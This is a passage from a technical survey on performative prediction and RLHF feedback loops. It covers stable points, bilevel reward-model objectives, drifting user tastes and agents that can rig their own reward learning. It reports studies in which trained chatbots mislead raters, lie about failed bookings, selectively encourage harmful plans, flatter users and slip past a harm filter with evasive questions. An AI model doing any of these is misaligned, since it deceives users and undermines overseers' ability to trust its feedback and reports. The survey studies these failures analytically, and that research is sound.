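In earlier work, Farina and Perdomo had shown that approximately stable mixtures exist however the data react. A team can find one by running any learning algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, then choosing at random among the models it produced. But a close approximation takes very many models, and each has to be in use long enough for people to react. The new algorithm needs roughly d log(1/a) models for d parameters and an error of a. With 10 parameters and an error of 0.001, that is about 70, ignoring constants and smaller factors. Farina and Perdomo prove that for small errors no method can do much better in the worst case. The algorithm therefore suits small models with convex losses but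 is impractical for a language model with billions of parameters.

They also explain how randomness helps, citing a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding a single stable model is PPAD-hard once εβ/γ is above 1 by some margin. That makes it at least as hard as finding an equilibrium in a general two-player game, for which nobody knows a fast method. If εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in a slightly stricter kind of stable mixture gives a single stable model.

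*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) considers reactions that are gradual but strong. In Hardt's example, a video platform predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes the videos with high predictions, which raises their watch time. Suppose a video's quality adds 1 minute to its watch time, relative to some baseline, and each predicted minute adds 2 more. Repeated retraining from a prediction of 0 gives predictions of 1, 3, 7 and then 15 minutes, and they grow without limit.

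Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can stop this. If the loss includes δ times the square of the prediction f, retraining replaces f with (1 + 2f)/(1 + δ). With δ = 3, the successive values of f are 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375, approaching 0.5. A video whose quality is worth 2 minutes ends up with a prediction of 1. The predictions are too small, but they still rank the videos by quality. Developers normally use such penalties to stop a model from fitting noise, but this one also keeps the model from amplifying its own predictions.

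Without the penalty, this platform still has a stable point, at −1. If it predicts that people will watch the good video for 1 minute less than the baseline, it shows the video less prominently and the prediction comes true, since 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1. A video twice as good would have a stable prediction of −2, so the better video would rank lower.

Hardt's result requires that quality has some effect of its own, and that the best new prediction is a linear function of the old one. For the ranking to hold, the reaction must also be equally strong for all videos. If prominence helps comedies more than lectures, a mediocre comedy can still end up above a good lecture.

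### Why the optimum can beat the stable point

In the loan example, retraining settles at θ = 0.143, but this is not the model with the lowest loss on its own data. That loss is

1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

and it is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.25. We can see why by splitting the loss into two parts. If the true probability of repayment is p and the forecast is q, the average squared error is p(1 − p) + (p − q)². The first part comes from chance and is largest when p is 1/2. The second comes from getting the probability wrong.

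| | Stable point | Optimum |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.143 | 0.25 |
| Forecast for good records | 64.3% | 75% |
| Good records that repay | 64.3% | 67.5% |
| Poor records that repay | 35.7% | 32.5% |
| Loss from chance | 0.2296 | 0.2194 |
| Loss from wrong probabilities | 0 | 0.0056 |
| Total loss | 0.2296 | 0.2250 |

The optimum's forecasts are wrong, but its total loss is lower than the stable model's. Its exaggerated forecasts push the probability of default further from 50 per cent, which makes outcomes easier to predict. Part of the improvement comes from applicants with poor records, who default more often than they would under the stable model. A bank that cares only about its squared error would prefer the optimum, against those applicants' interests.

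If the bank started at the optimum and retrained on the data that model produces, it would get θ = 0.175, and further retraining would lead back to 0.143. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the optimum and the point where retraining settles are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. In the loan example, with θ between 0 and 1, this bound is 0.6, while the true distance is 0.107. The distance can matter a great deal in harder problems. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues cite a study by Kabra and Patel in which retraining settled far from the optimum, or never settled, under simple and realistic reactions.

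Retraining also gives a team no systematic way to look for the optimum, because that requires knowing how the data would change under models the team hasn't used. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, propose trying out models partly to learn this. After each trial, the team can compute how any other model would have done on the same data, so the only uncertainty is how the data would change if it used that other model. In the loan example, trying θ = 0 and θ = 0.1 would show repayment rates of 60 and 63 per cent. A bank that knew the effect was linear could calculate that ε = 0.3 and use the optimal θ next.

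### Ignoring the effect or using it

Retraining and full optimisation follow different slopes. In the loan example, let φ be the model that applicants react to and θ the model whose forecasts the bank scores. The loss is then

1/4 + θ² − 2(μ + εφ)θ

The slope of the loss is 2θ − 2(μ + εφ) in θ and −2εθ in φ. Retraining treats the data as given and uses only the first slope. At the stable point the first slope is zero and the second is −0.086, so the loss would fall if θ and φ rose together. Full optimisation uses the sum of the two slopes, which is zero at θ = φ = 0.25 because the slopes there are +0.15 and −0.15.

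Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues study institutions that show people one model while using another. If the bank announced that applicants with good records are certain to repay and those with poor records are certain to default (φ = 0.5), repayment rates would be 75 and 25 per cent. The bank could then privately forecast those rates, which would reduce its loss to 0.1875.

Ignoring the policy's effect on the data can also make learning possible. If a trainer gives exact advantages as labels, the policy's average label is zero whether it always takes the worst action or always takes the best one. An algorithm that searched for the policy with the highest average label, and counted the policy's effect on the labels, would score all policies equally. COACH can learn from these labels because its update treats each label as fixed and ignores the praise that the learner will lose by improving.

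Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019), an informal essay, calls a learner a partial agent if it optimises through some channels of influence and ignores others. Programmers can cause this deliberately with a "stop-gradient", which treats part of a formula as a constant when computing slopes. Demski asks why partial agency also arises without one, as in supervised learning.

The essay's answer depends on how training assigns credit. Suppose a network could answer one question badly in a way that makes the next question easier. The bad answer adds 1 to the loss on the first question and lowers the loss on the second by 3. Training weakens whatever produced the bad answer, because it credits that part only with the loss on the first question. It strengthens everything that does well on the second question, including parts that had nothing to do with the bad answer. This manipulation therefore tends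 to disappear, even though it would have lowered the total loss by 2. Reinforcement learning can preserve it by crediting earlier actions with later rewards, as in the example of the rater who learns to like bullet points. Demski thinks limiting credit to the current question is good in a predictor, because we want its beliefs to fit the world and not the other way round.

In the comments, Wei Dai objects that training might produce a network that pursues low loss as its own goal. If such a network became capable enough, it might overwrite the stored labels or its recorded loss. Another commenter doubts that training would produce a goal as complicated as the contents of a memory location when simpler goals would do nearly as well. The reply is that "nearly as well" might not be good enough after enough training on varied data. Demski accepts that crediting each answer separately doesn't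 rule out Dai's case, and claims only that training discourages manipulation as long as the training setup stays intact.

Another comment attributes partial agency to the assumption that data points are independent. Demski replies that Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method without that assumption, doesn't favour manipulation either. It scores every hypothesis on its predictions, including those that benefit from a manipulation without giving up anything to bring it about. A third objector suggested that evolutionary algorithms would favour manipulation because they select whole models, but later withdrew the argument.

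### RLHF as a problem with two levels

When developers repeat the RLHF cycle, the reward model influences its own training data through the policy, so developers face the same choice between ignoring this effect and using it. They usually ignore it when they fit the reward model, and if the cycle settles, it settles at a stable point.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, argue that the usual objective is incorrect for this reason. They propose a problem with two levels. On the lower level, θ*(ν) is the policy that earns the most reward from a reward model with parameters ν. On the upper level, the developers choose ν to maximise

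G(ν) = E[ y log Pν(τ₀ beats τ₁) + (1 − y) log Pν(τ₁ beats τ₀) ]

where τ₀ and τ₁ are two attempts by the policy θ*(ν). The label y is 1 if the rater prefers τ₀ and 0 otherwise, and Pν is the reward model's Bradley-Terry probability. The expression in brackets, which we can call U, is the usual loss of a reward model with the sign reversed. The new element is that each candidate reward model faces comparisons between outputs of the policy that it would itself produce. The solution is therefore a performative optimum.

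The slope of this objective has two terms:

∇G = E[ U · Σ ∇ν log πθ*(ν)(a | s) ] + E[ ∇ν U ]

The sum runs over the actions a that the policy takes in the situations s of the two attempts. The second term is the ordinary one for fitting a reward model to given data. The first, extra term accounts for how a change in the reward model would change the policy and therefore the comparisons. Computing this term exactly requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter of the policy, which means a trillion entries for a policy with a million parameters.

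Chakraborty and colleagues tested their method on simulated robot tasks and report that, in the best case, it needed 63 per cent fewer samples than earlier methods.

For language models, Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, avoid the matrix altogether. If a policy π maximises reward minus the KL penalty, its probabilities reveal the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + a term that depends only on x

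Here π₀ is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty. The last term cancels when raters compare two answers to the same prompt. Ding and colleagues can therefore replace the reward model with this expression and train the policy directly on comparisons, as an earlier method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) does. They maximise the average of

F = log σ( β log( π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x) ) − β log( π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x) ) )

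where y₁ is the preferred answer, y₂ is the other one, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). Both answers come from the current policy. The slope again has two terms. One is the slope that DPO uses, and the other is

E[ ( ∇ log π(y₁ | x) + ∇ log π(y₂ | x) ) F ]

which has the form of a policy-gradient update with F as the reward. Ding and colleagues report better results than with existing methods, at little extra computational cost.

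Accounting for the policy's effect on the data makes training harder to analyse. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) extends SAIL to rankings of several answers. With a simple class of policies and a fixed set of answers, the objective is convex, and the paper proves that training approaches the best possible value. When the current policy writes the answers, the objective is no longer convex, and the paper proves only that training gets close to a point where the slope is nearly zero. Raters rank a given set of answers by the same rule in both settings. *On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization* (Gaur, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) does prove convergence to the best value for neural networks, but the proof has to assume that the slope is nearly zero only near the best value.

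### When easy comparisons win

Both PARL's objective for RLHF and SAIL's measure how well the reward model predicts the raters, and some comparisons are easier to predict than others. Suppose that raters split 95 to 5 on a pair of answers, and that the reward model predicts exactly this split. Its average score on the pair is

0.95 log 0.95 + 0.05 log 0.05 = −0.20

If the raters split evenly and the reward model again predicts that split exactly, its average score is log 0.5, or −0.69. Both predictions match the raters perfectly, but the objective favours a policy that produces the first kind of pair.

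A small calculation with SAIL's objective shows how far this can go. Suppose that the policy can give a good answer or a bad one, and that the starting model gives each half the time. Let β be 1, and let the good answer be stronger by 3 on the Bradley-Terry scale, so that raters prefer it to the bad one 95 per cent of the time. Two answers of the same kind split the raters evenly. The gap between the two answers' rewards then determines both how often the policy gives the good answer and how well the reward model predicts the raters:

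| Gap in reward | Good answers | Pairs with one of each | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | −0.69 |
| 1.15 | 76% | 37% | −0.56 |
| 2 | 88% | 21% | −0.59 |
| 3 (accurate) | 95% | 9% | −0.65 |

The objective is highest at a gap of about 1.15, where the reward model underrates the good answer and the policy gives the bad one about a quarter of the time. These bad answers raise the score because they replace hard comparisons between two good answers with easy ones. At the bank's optimum, wrong forecasts likewise made the outcomes easier to predict. The stable point, an accurate gap of 3, is the better model here. Ordinary retraining would find it from any large enough sample that includes both kinds of answer, because the raters' rule is fixed.

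These figures come from the formula, not from an experiment. Ding and colleagues make nearly the same point when they note that the extra term guides the policy towards pairs of answers with a high F. F is high when the policy's implied reward clearly favours the answer the rater chose.

The good experimental results don't rule out this problem. Only pairs with one answer of each kind carry information about the gap, and there are four times as many of them with a gap of 1.15 as with a gap of 3. A policy that still gives some bad answers may therefore help a poor reward model improve quickly, and so save samples early in training. The algorithms also only approximate their objectives, and Ding and colleagues warn that the approximations used for PARL's extra term can be arbitrarily bad.

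PARL's general framework lets developers replace the upper-level objective, the reward model's accuracy, with a separate measure of how good the policy's behaviour is. The extra term then favours reward models that lead to good behaviour. For a simulated robot, the measure might be the distance it walks. For summaries or advice, developers would have to derive it from people's judgements, usually by fitting another reward model.

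## Trainers whose judgement the model changes

The theorems on retraining don't cover a rater whose taste changes with what they read. Such a rater is a dynamical part of the learning system, and also an optimised part if training rewards the policy for changing their taste. But their taste can change a lot even without that reward.

### Tastes that follow the output

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform whose users pick their favourites among a model's outputs. The platform retrains the model on these picks, and the users' taste then moves towards what the new model shows them.

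Each output x has a list of features φ(x), such as how formal or humorous a text is. A matching list of weights w describes the users' shared taste. The output's appeal, r(x), is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. Users tend to pick the more appealing outputs, and a number τ sets how consistently they do so. With two candidates, their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with τr(x) as the score.

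Two equations describe each round:

pₜ₊₁(x) = (1 − η) p_ref(x) + η pₜ(x) Hₜ(x)

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − κ) wₜ + κ φ̄(pₜ₊₁)

The first equation describes the retraining step. In round t, the model produces x with probability pₜ(x), and Hₜ(x) is the factor by which the users' picks raise or lower that probability. If users choose among very many candidates, H is proportional to exp(τr). A fraction η of the training data comes from the picks, and the rest is reference data, such as real photographs, with a fixed distribution p_ref. In the second equation, φ̄ is the average of the features over the new model's outputs, and κ sets how fast the users' taste moves towards those outputs.

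Suppose that a model writes only bulleted and plain answers, and that these have no features in common. Users start with a taste of 0.4 for bullets and 0.6 for plain text, but 90 per cent of the answers have bullets. With τ = 1, κ = 0.5 and no reference data, the equations give:

| Round | Taste for bullets | Bulleted answers | Bulleted answers if taste stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 90% | 90% |
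| 1 | 0.64 | 88% | 88% |
| 2 | 0.77 | 91% | 86% |
| 3 | 0.86 | 94% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 97% | 80% |

Users with a fixed taste would reduce bulleted answers to half after 11 rounds and to 2 per cent after 30. Users whose taste drifts start to like bullets before their choices can eliminate them, and bulleted answers become dominant.

An answer enters the next training set only if a user picks it, regardless of how it affects later picks. The users are therefore part of the system's dynamics, but training does not optimise them.

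### When one output takes over

Without reference data, retraining leaves the model unchanged only if users find every output it still produces equally appealing. Any single output can therefore be an end point, where the model produces only that output and the users' taste matches it exactly. Wei and colleagues prove that the system moves to such an end point if it starts close enough. For outputs with no features in common, this means that the model already produces the end-point output more than 87.5 per cent of the time, and that the distance between the users' taste and that output's features is at most 0.25. The required share can be higher if users are not very selective. The example above meets both conditions by round 3.

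The stronger claim in the paper's introduction is that any output with even a slight advantage in current appeal eventually dominates. The example contradicts this, since users at first preferred plain answers, which did not end up dominating.

Enough reference data removes the dependence on the starting point. If

η (L_p + 2L_w) < 1, where L_p = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τe^(4τ),

then the model and the users' taste converge to one equilibrium from any start. The proof shows that each round shrinks the distance between any two starting points, as in the convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues. L_p limits how strongly a change in the model's outputs carries over to the next round, and L_w does the same for a change in taste.

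This condition is far stricter than necessary. If users pick completely at random (τ = 0), it requires η to be below 1/6, even though any amount of reference data would be enough in that case. With τ = 5, the value in the main experiments, it requires η to be below about one in ten billion.

The experiments used an image generator and CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each of 20 rounds, the generator made 10,000 pictures, and a program simulating users picked 5,000 of them. When the simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes and training used only their picks, aeroplanes rose from about 10 per cent of the pictures to over 95 per cent. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. When half of the training data was reference data, aeroplanes levelled off at about 50 per cent. With 90 per cent reference data, the classes stayed roughly equal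 whichever class the users initially preferred. A second type of generator collapsed more slowly, reaching 58 to 59 per cent aeroplanes after ten rounds in each of three runs.

These results are weak evidence about the effect of changing tastes, because the users' taste hardly changed. With κ = 0.01, at least 82 per cent of the original taste remained after 20 rounds, and as aeroplanes filled the output, they pulled the taste back towards aeroplanes. Users with a fixed preference for aeroplanes would have caused much the same collapse. When the researchers raised κ to 0.3, the collapse was slower, because the users' taste first drifted towards the mixture of pictures they were seeing.

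Wei and colleagues cite studies of writing assistants as evidence that real people drift. In one, by Jakesch and colleagues, a biased assistant shifted its users' opinions on the topic they were writing about. But a change in opinion is not the same as a change in how people rate outputs, and the image experiments had no human users.

The platform can also use reference data to steer the outcome. In one test, the researchers wanted four classes to keep at least 8 per cent of the output each. An even mixture of reference pictures, making up half the training data, left all four below that level. A mixture weighted towards the four classes kept them all above it, although reference pictures made up only a third of the data. The weighted mixture cost about 7 per cent more because pictures of those classes were expensive. But where the theorem applies, a platform that picks reference data to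 keep its output varied also determines its users' final taste, because both depend on the reference data and their share.

### Learning a goal while pursuing it

A different problem arises when an agent can gain by influencing the reward function it learns. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn their reward function while maximising it. Their example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. The child values success as a banker at 10 and success as a doctor at 1, because banking is easier.

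Suppose the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". A child who knows this and wants the highest final reward asks the mother. The child learns nothing from the conversation, having already known both answers, but the conversation determines which reward function applies.

To define this precisely, let h be a complete history of what the agent did and observed. A learning process gives each possible reward function R a probability P(R | h). Averaging the reward functions with these probabilities gives R̄(h). The process is *unriggable* if the average

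Σ P(h | π) R̄(h), summed over all histories h,

is the same for every policy π, and this remains true from any point partway through. Otherwise it is *riggable*. An agent in an unriggable process can't push its expected reward function in a direction it prefers.

The process is *uninfluenceable* if the agent is only finding out a fact about the world that its actions cannot change. With ω for the possible states of the world, this means that

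P(R | h) = Σ P(R | ω) P(ω | h), summed over all ω.

The history tells the agent which world it is in, and the world determines the reward function. What the child believes about its parents decides which definition fits:

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents agree, on either career with equal chance | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
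| Each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

In the middle row, choosing a parent doesn't change the odds. But in a world where the parents disagree, the child's choice still determines the career, so no fact about that world settles which career is right.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the converse holds only in a weaker sense. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process has the same average reward function after every history, if the set of possible worlds is large enough. This substitute can be strange. For the middle row, in the world where both parents would say "banker", its reward is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. In worlds where the parents disagree,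 it is half of each. A child who hears "banker" from its mother could be in either kind of world, and the average of the two is the banker's reward.

Unriggable learning can still lead to very bad behaviour. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if it wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white victory is 50 per cent either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps anyway, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

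### Asking the convenient supervisor

Riggable learning can make an agent accept a loss that no possible goal would justify. If the child loses 1 point by asking the mother, whichever career the child ends up with, the child still asks her, because doing so earns 10 − 1 = 9 points instead of 1.

Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid to show such behaviour. Money lies one step north of the start and a stethoscope one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. Every step subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward, and an agent that asks nobody counts half of each reward.

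The researchers compared this standard agent with a *counterfactual* agent, whose goal is whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her. The counterfactual agent can't change that answer by asking someone else. The researchers scored both agents using the mother's answer as the correct one.

| Parents' answers | What the standard agent learns to do | Reward by its own count | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
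|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walks to the mother, then to the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the standard agent wastes four steps collecting an answer it can already predict. In the second row, it avoids a question because it predicts an unwelcome answer.

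Neither parent changes their mind, but the agent's actions change the recorded answer, and training rewards the agent for getting a convenient one. If we count the record as part of the trainer, the trainer is an optimised part of the system, even though the people in it have stayed the same. An agent that could change the father's mind would have the same incentive to do so.

### Raters misled after RLHF

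The best-known evidence from human evaluators of language models concerns a weakness the evaluators already had. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a given problem.

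For the questions, the training reward came from one of two reward models. One was fitted to judgements of similar arguments, and the other to general preferences collected by Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed two simple tests and 0 otherwise. The researchers chose this rule because people checking programs tended to write a few simple tests.

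They then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, with limits of three minutes per answer and ten minutes per program. The judges had the text in front of them or could run the program, and they didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. Correctness barely improved with training, but approval rose:

| Training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
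|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for these questions | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5 per cent is worse than tossing a coin. Judges used the full three minutes on answers from both models and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained one, so lower effort doesn't explain the increase. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and made more consistent arguments for them. They also wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the judges' own tests.

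Wen and colleagues showed that the trained model's mistakes were harder to catch, which they describe as RLHF weakening people's ability to evaluate. But the judges gave no feedback during training, and the researchers didn't measure whether reading the outputs changed them. To find out whether the judges themselves had become worse, the researchers would have had to retest them on outputs of the original difficulty.

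A later critique casts doubt on how far the study's results apply to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that it cut the texts from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than 500. They estimate that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered from the shortened texts. The reward models received none of the text, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

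They gave both models the full text, switched to a newer language model, let it reason before answering, and repeated the training with the general reward model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they put the missing-text problems back but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly improved, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Restoring the text therefore accounts for most of the gain, but it does not explain why accuracy stopped falling.

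Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the models in the other two settings. The original judges did accept more wrong outputs, and that finding stands. It's now less clear that RLHF would produce such persuasive wrong answers if the model could find the right ones. (For the programming task, the critique found that the code cut off about a third of the prompts, a smaller problem than with the questions.)

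### Training on users' approval

Users differ from hired raters because the model may have a good deal of information about the person giving the feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from users simulated by other language models. The chatbot had already had safety training, and its behaviour was almost entirely acceptable at first.

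Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage users who wanted support for harmful plans, agree with extreme political views and claim that failed bookings had succeeded. In one experiment with therapy-like conversations, only 2 per cent of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving the others appropriate advice.

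Whether these simulated users changed depends on the task. In the therapy conversations, a user stated a wish, the chatbot replied once and the user rated the reply. Some users would always have rewarded encouragement, so the chatbot exploited a fixed weakness. The booking users couldn't see the error message, and the chatbot took advantage of this by falsely reporting success.

A task in which users asked a chatbot whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, comes closer to changing the trainer. The chatbot's reply affected the user's decision, and a user who went ahead had a good experience and tended to give higher ratings afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks. Training therefore rewarded it for changing the user's situation in a way that raised a later label, so the user was an optimised part of the system within that conversation. But the researchers built this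 reaction into the simulation and call the set-up unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training was unstable and produced no significant increase in harm compared with conversations of one or two steps.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour gave mixed results. Adding safety examples had little effect, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking with questions that got past the filter, such as whether they really wanted to travel in that weather.

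The clearest case with real users is an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down in training. It blamed the problem on paying too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

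By this account, the company relied on a poor measure of what users wanted. Someone whose taste hasn't changed may enjoy one flattering reply and still dislike a chatbot that flatters them every day. OpenAI's explanation is therefore consistent with a fixed weakness in the feedback, and it includes no measurements of whether the update changed users' standards. OpenAI itself was the trainer that responded to the model, which made it a dynamical part of the slower cycle of releases.

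Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising user feedback has led production systems to mislead people. Their criticism concerns training on hired annotators' judgements. Williams and colleagues likewise expect annotators to be harder to exploit, because a model generally has no information about the annotator who will judge it and can only learn tricks that work on most annotators. Carroll worked on both Chandna and colleagues' critique and the simulations with gullible users.

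### When a trainer should have a change of mind

Keeping the trainer's judgement fixed isn't always desirable, because it also prevents changes for the better. A student who at first wants only the answer may come to value the explanation, and a rater may learn from a good summary what to look for in the next one.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes such cases. The reward depends on the situation, the action and θ, which now stands for the person's current values. The agent's actions can change θ, so anyone calculating the total reward has to specify which θ to use.

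Suppose a student rates two kinds of answer, first before and then after a month of worked explanations:

| | Answer only | Worked explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings at the start | 6 | 4 |
| Ratings a month later | 3 | 8 |

The student at first rates answers alone higher than explanations, but later rates explanations higher. A tutor that maximises total ratings over a long enough period will give explanations to cause this change, accepting a rating of 4 now to get an 8 later.

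But the same numbers could describe flattery instead of worked explanations. A user who once rated flattery at 4 may rate it at 8 after a month, and may now find a plain answer cold. The two cases differ in how the change came about, but the ratings are identical, so no rule that uses only ratings can favour education over manipulation.

The paper compares eight notions of alignment for such settings and finds that each may either allow undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical. For example, judging everything by the student's first ratings rules out flattery, but also teaching the student to like explanations. Judging by the final ratings permits both.

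Some influences are easier to classify because we can examine how the model exerted them. The booking chatbot lied, and the advice chatbot hid risks that would have mattered to the decision. A tutor that shows correct working gives the student reasons they can check. Developers could therefore restrict how a model may change people, instead of penalising every change. Asking people whether they approve of the change is a weaker test, because a user who has come to depend on flattery may sincerely approve.

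Uninfluenceable learning has a similar drawback. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so developers have to settle much of it rigorously in advance. If a developer can correct the goal after seeing the results, the agent has some opportunity to influence the correction.

Their counterfactual method allows some legitimate change in the supervisor's judgement. It fixes a default policy and uses what the supervisor would say under that policy. The default policy can include informing the supervisor. For example, it could have a rater read ten reports by independent writers before stating what makes a good one. The agent would pursue the standard the rater would reach this way, and would gain nothing by pushing the rater towards another. But somebody would have to choose the ten reports and estimate the rater's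 final standard without letting the agent write what the rater reads.

### Modelling what the evaluator believes

One proposal for cases where the output changes only the trainer's beliefs is to model those beliefs. A user who gives a thumbs-up to a false booking confirmation does so because they want a booking and think there is one, not because they like false confirmations.

Suppose a successful booking is worth 10 points to the user and a failed one is worth 0. A user who reads "Your flight is booked" is 95 per cent sure that it is, and gives 9.5 points. A user who reads that the booking system returned an error gives 0. When the booking has failed, training on these ratings therefore favours the lie by 9.5 points. If developers know how confident the user was, they can calculate the value of a real booking as 9.5 / 0.95 = 10. They can then check the system's records and award 10 points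 for bookings that exist and 0 for those that don't. The lie then earns 0, but so does an honest error message, unless the developers also reward honesty.

This makes the learning process closer to an uninfluenceable one, because the reward depends on whether the booking exists rather than on what the chatbot can make the user think. The user's beliefs can still change during the conversation, but training no longer rewards the chatbot for misleading the user.

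The method requires a good model of the evaluator's beliefs and some other way to find out what happened. In the booking task, the records show whether the flight exists. For a question about a long text, the developers may be relying on raters because nobody has worked out the answer. A model of the rater would not supply the correct judgement there, but it could still indicate which judgements deserve less trust, such as those a rater made in three minutes with no time to check the evidence.

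Correcting for false beliefs also does not help when a user's tastes have changed. A user who has come to prefer flattery may know exactly what the chatbot is doing, so the correction would leave that user's ratings unchanged.

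## How RLHF handles fixed and policy-dependent labels

In RLHF, raters can respond to the policy only when developers collect new labels. The main variants differ in how often developers do this and whose answers the raters judge.

| Method | Who writes the judged answers | Who judges during training | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on stored comparisons | Other models or the starting model, before training | Nobody | Answers and labels |
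| Reinforcement learning against a frozen reward model | The current policy | The reward model | Human labels and reward model |
| Online preference optimisation | The current policy | Usually a frozen preference model | The judge's rule |
| Repeated rounds of human labels | The latest policy, once per round | Raters, then a new reward model | The raters' rule, if they are consistent |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) on a stored dataset uses fixed labels. A frozen reward or preference model scores new answers by an unchanging rule, so the policy affects the labels only through the answers it samples.

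When RLHF is repeated in rounds, the reward model changes even if the raters keep to one rule. It learns from one policy's answers and then scores the next policy's, so the same answer might get 7 points in round 1 and 5 in round 3. The reward model is therefore a dynamical part of the learning system, but not an optimised part, because in each round the policy is rewarded only for its current scores.

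### Stored comparisons and DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Like SAIL, DPO takes the reward from the policy's own probabilities and puts it into the Bradley-Terry formula. If a rater preferred answer y₁ to answer y₂, the loss is

−log σ( β log( π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x) ) − β log( π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x) ) )

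As before, π₀ is the frozen starting model, β is the strength of the penalty and σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). DPO reads both answers from a file, whereas SAIL uses the same expression with answers from the current policy. DPO and ordinary RLHF share an underlying objective. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that only the policy changes in this objective.

Each training step pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down. The strength of the push is proportional to

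w = σ( r̂(y₂) − r̂(y₁) )

where r̂ is the reward that the policy's probabilities imply, β log(π/π₀). At the start, π equals π₀, both implied rewards are 0 and w is 0.5. As the policy comes to favour the preferred answer, w shrinks. With β = 0.1, w falls to 0.05 only when the odds between the two answers have shifted by a factor of about 6 trillion. That is less extreme than it sounds, because the probability of a long answer is a product over its tokens. A shift of 34 per cent per token is enough for an answer of 100 tokens.

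The loss depends on how the two probabilities have changed relative to each other, and very different policies can achieve the same relative change. Suppose that the starting model gives each of two answers 10 per cent of the time, and that β is 1:

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Answers nobody judged | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.69 |
| One trained policy | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.18 |
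| Another trained policy | 5% | 1% | 94% | 0.18 |

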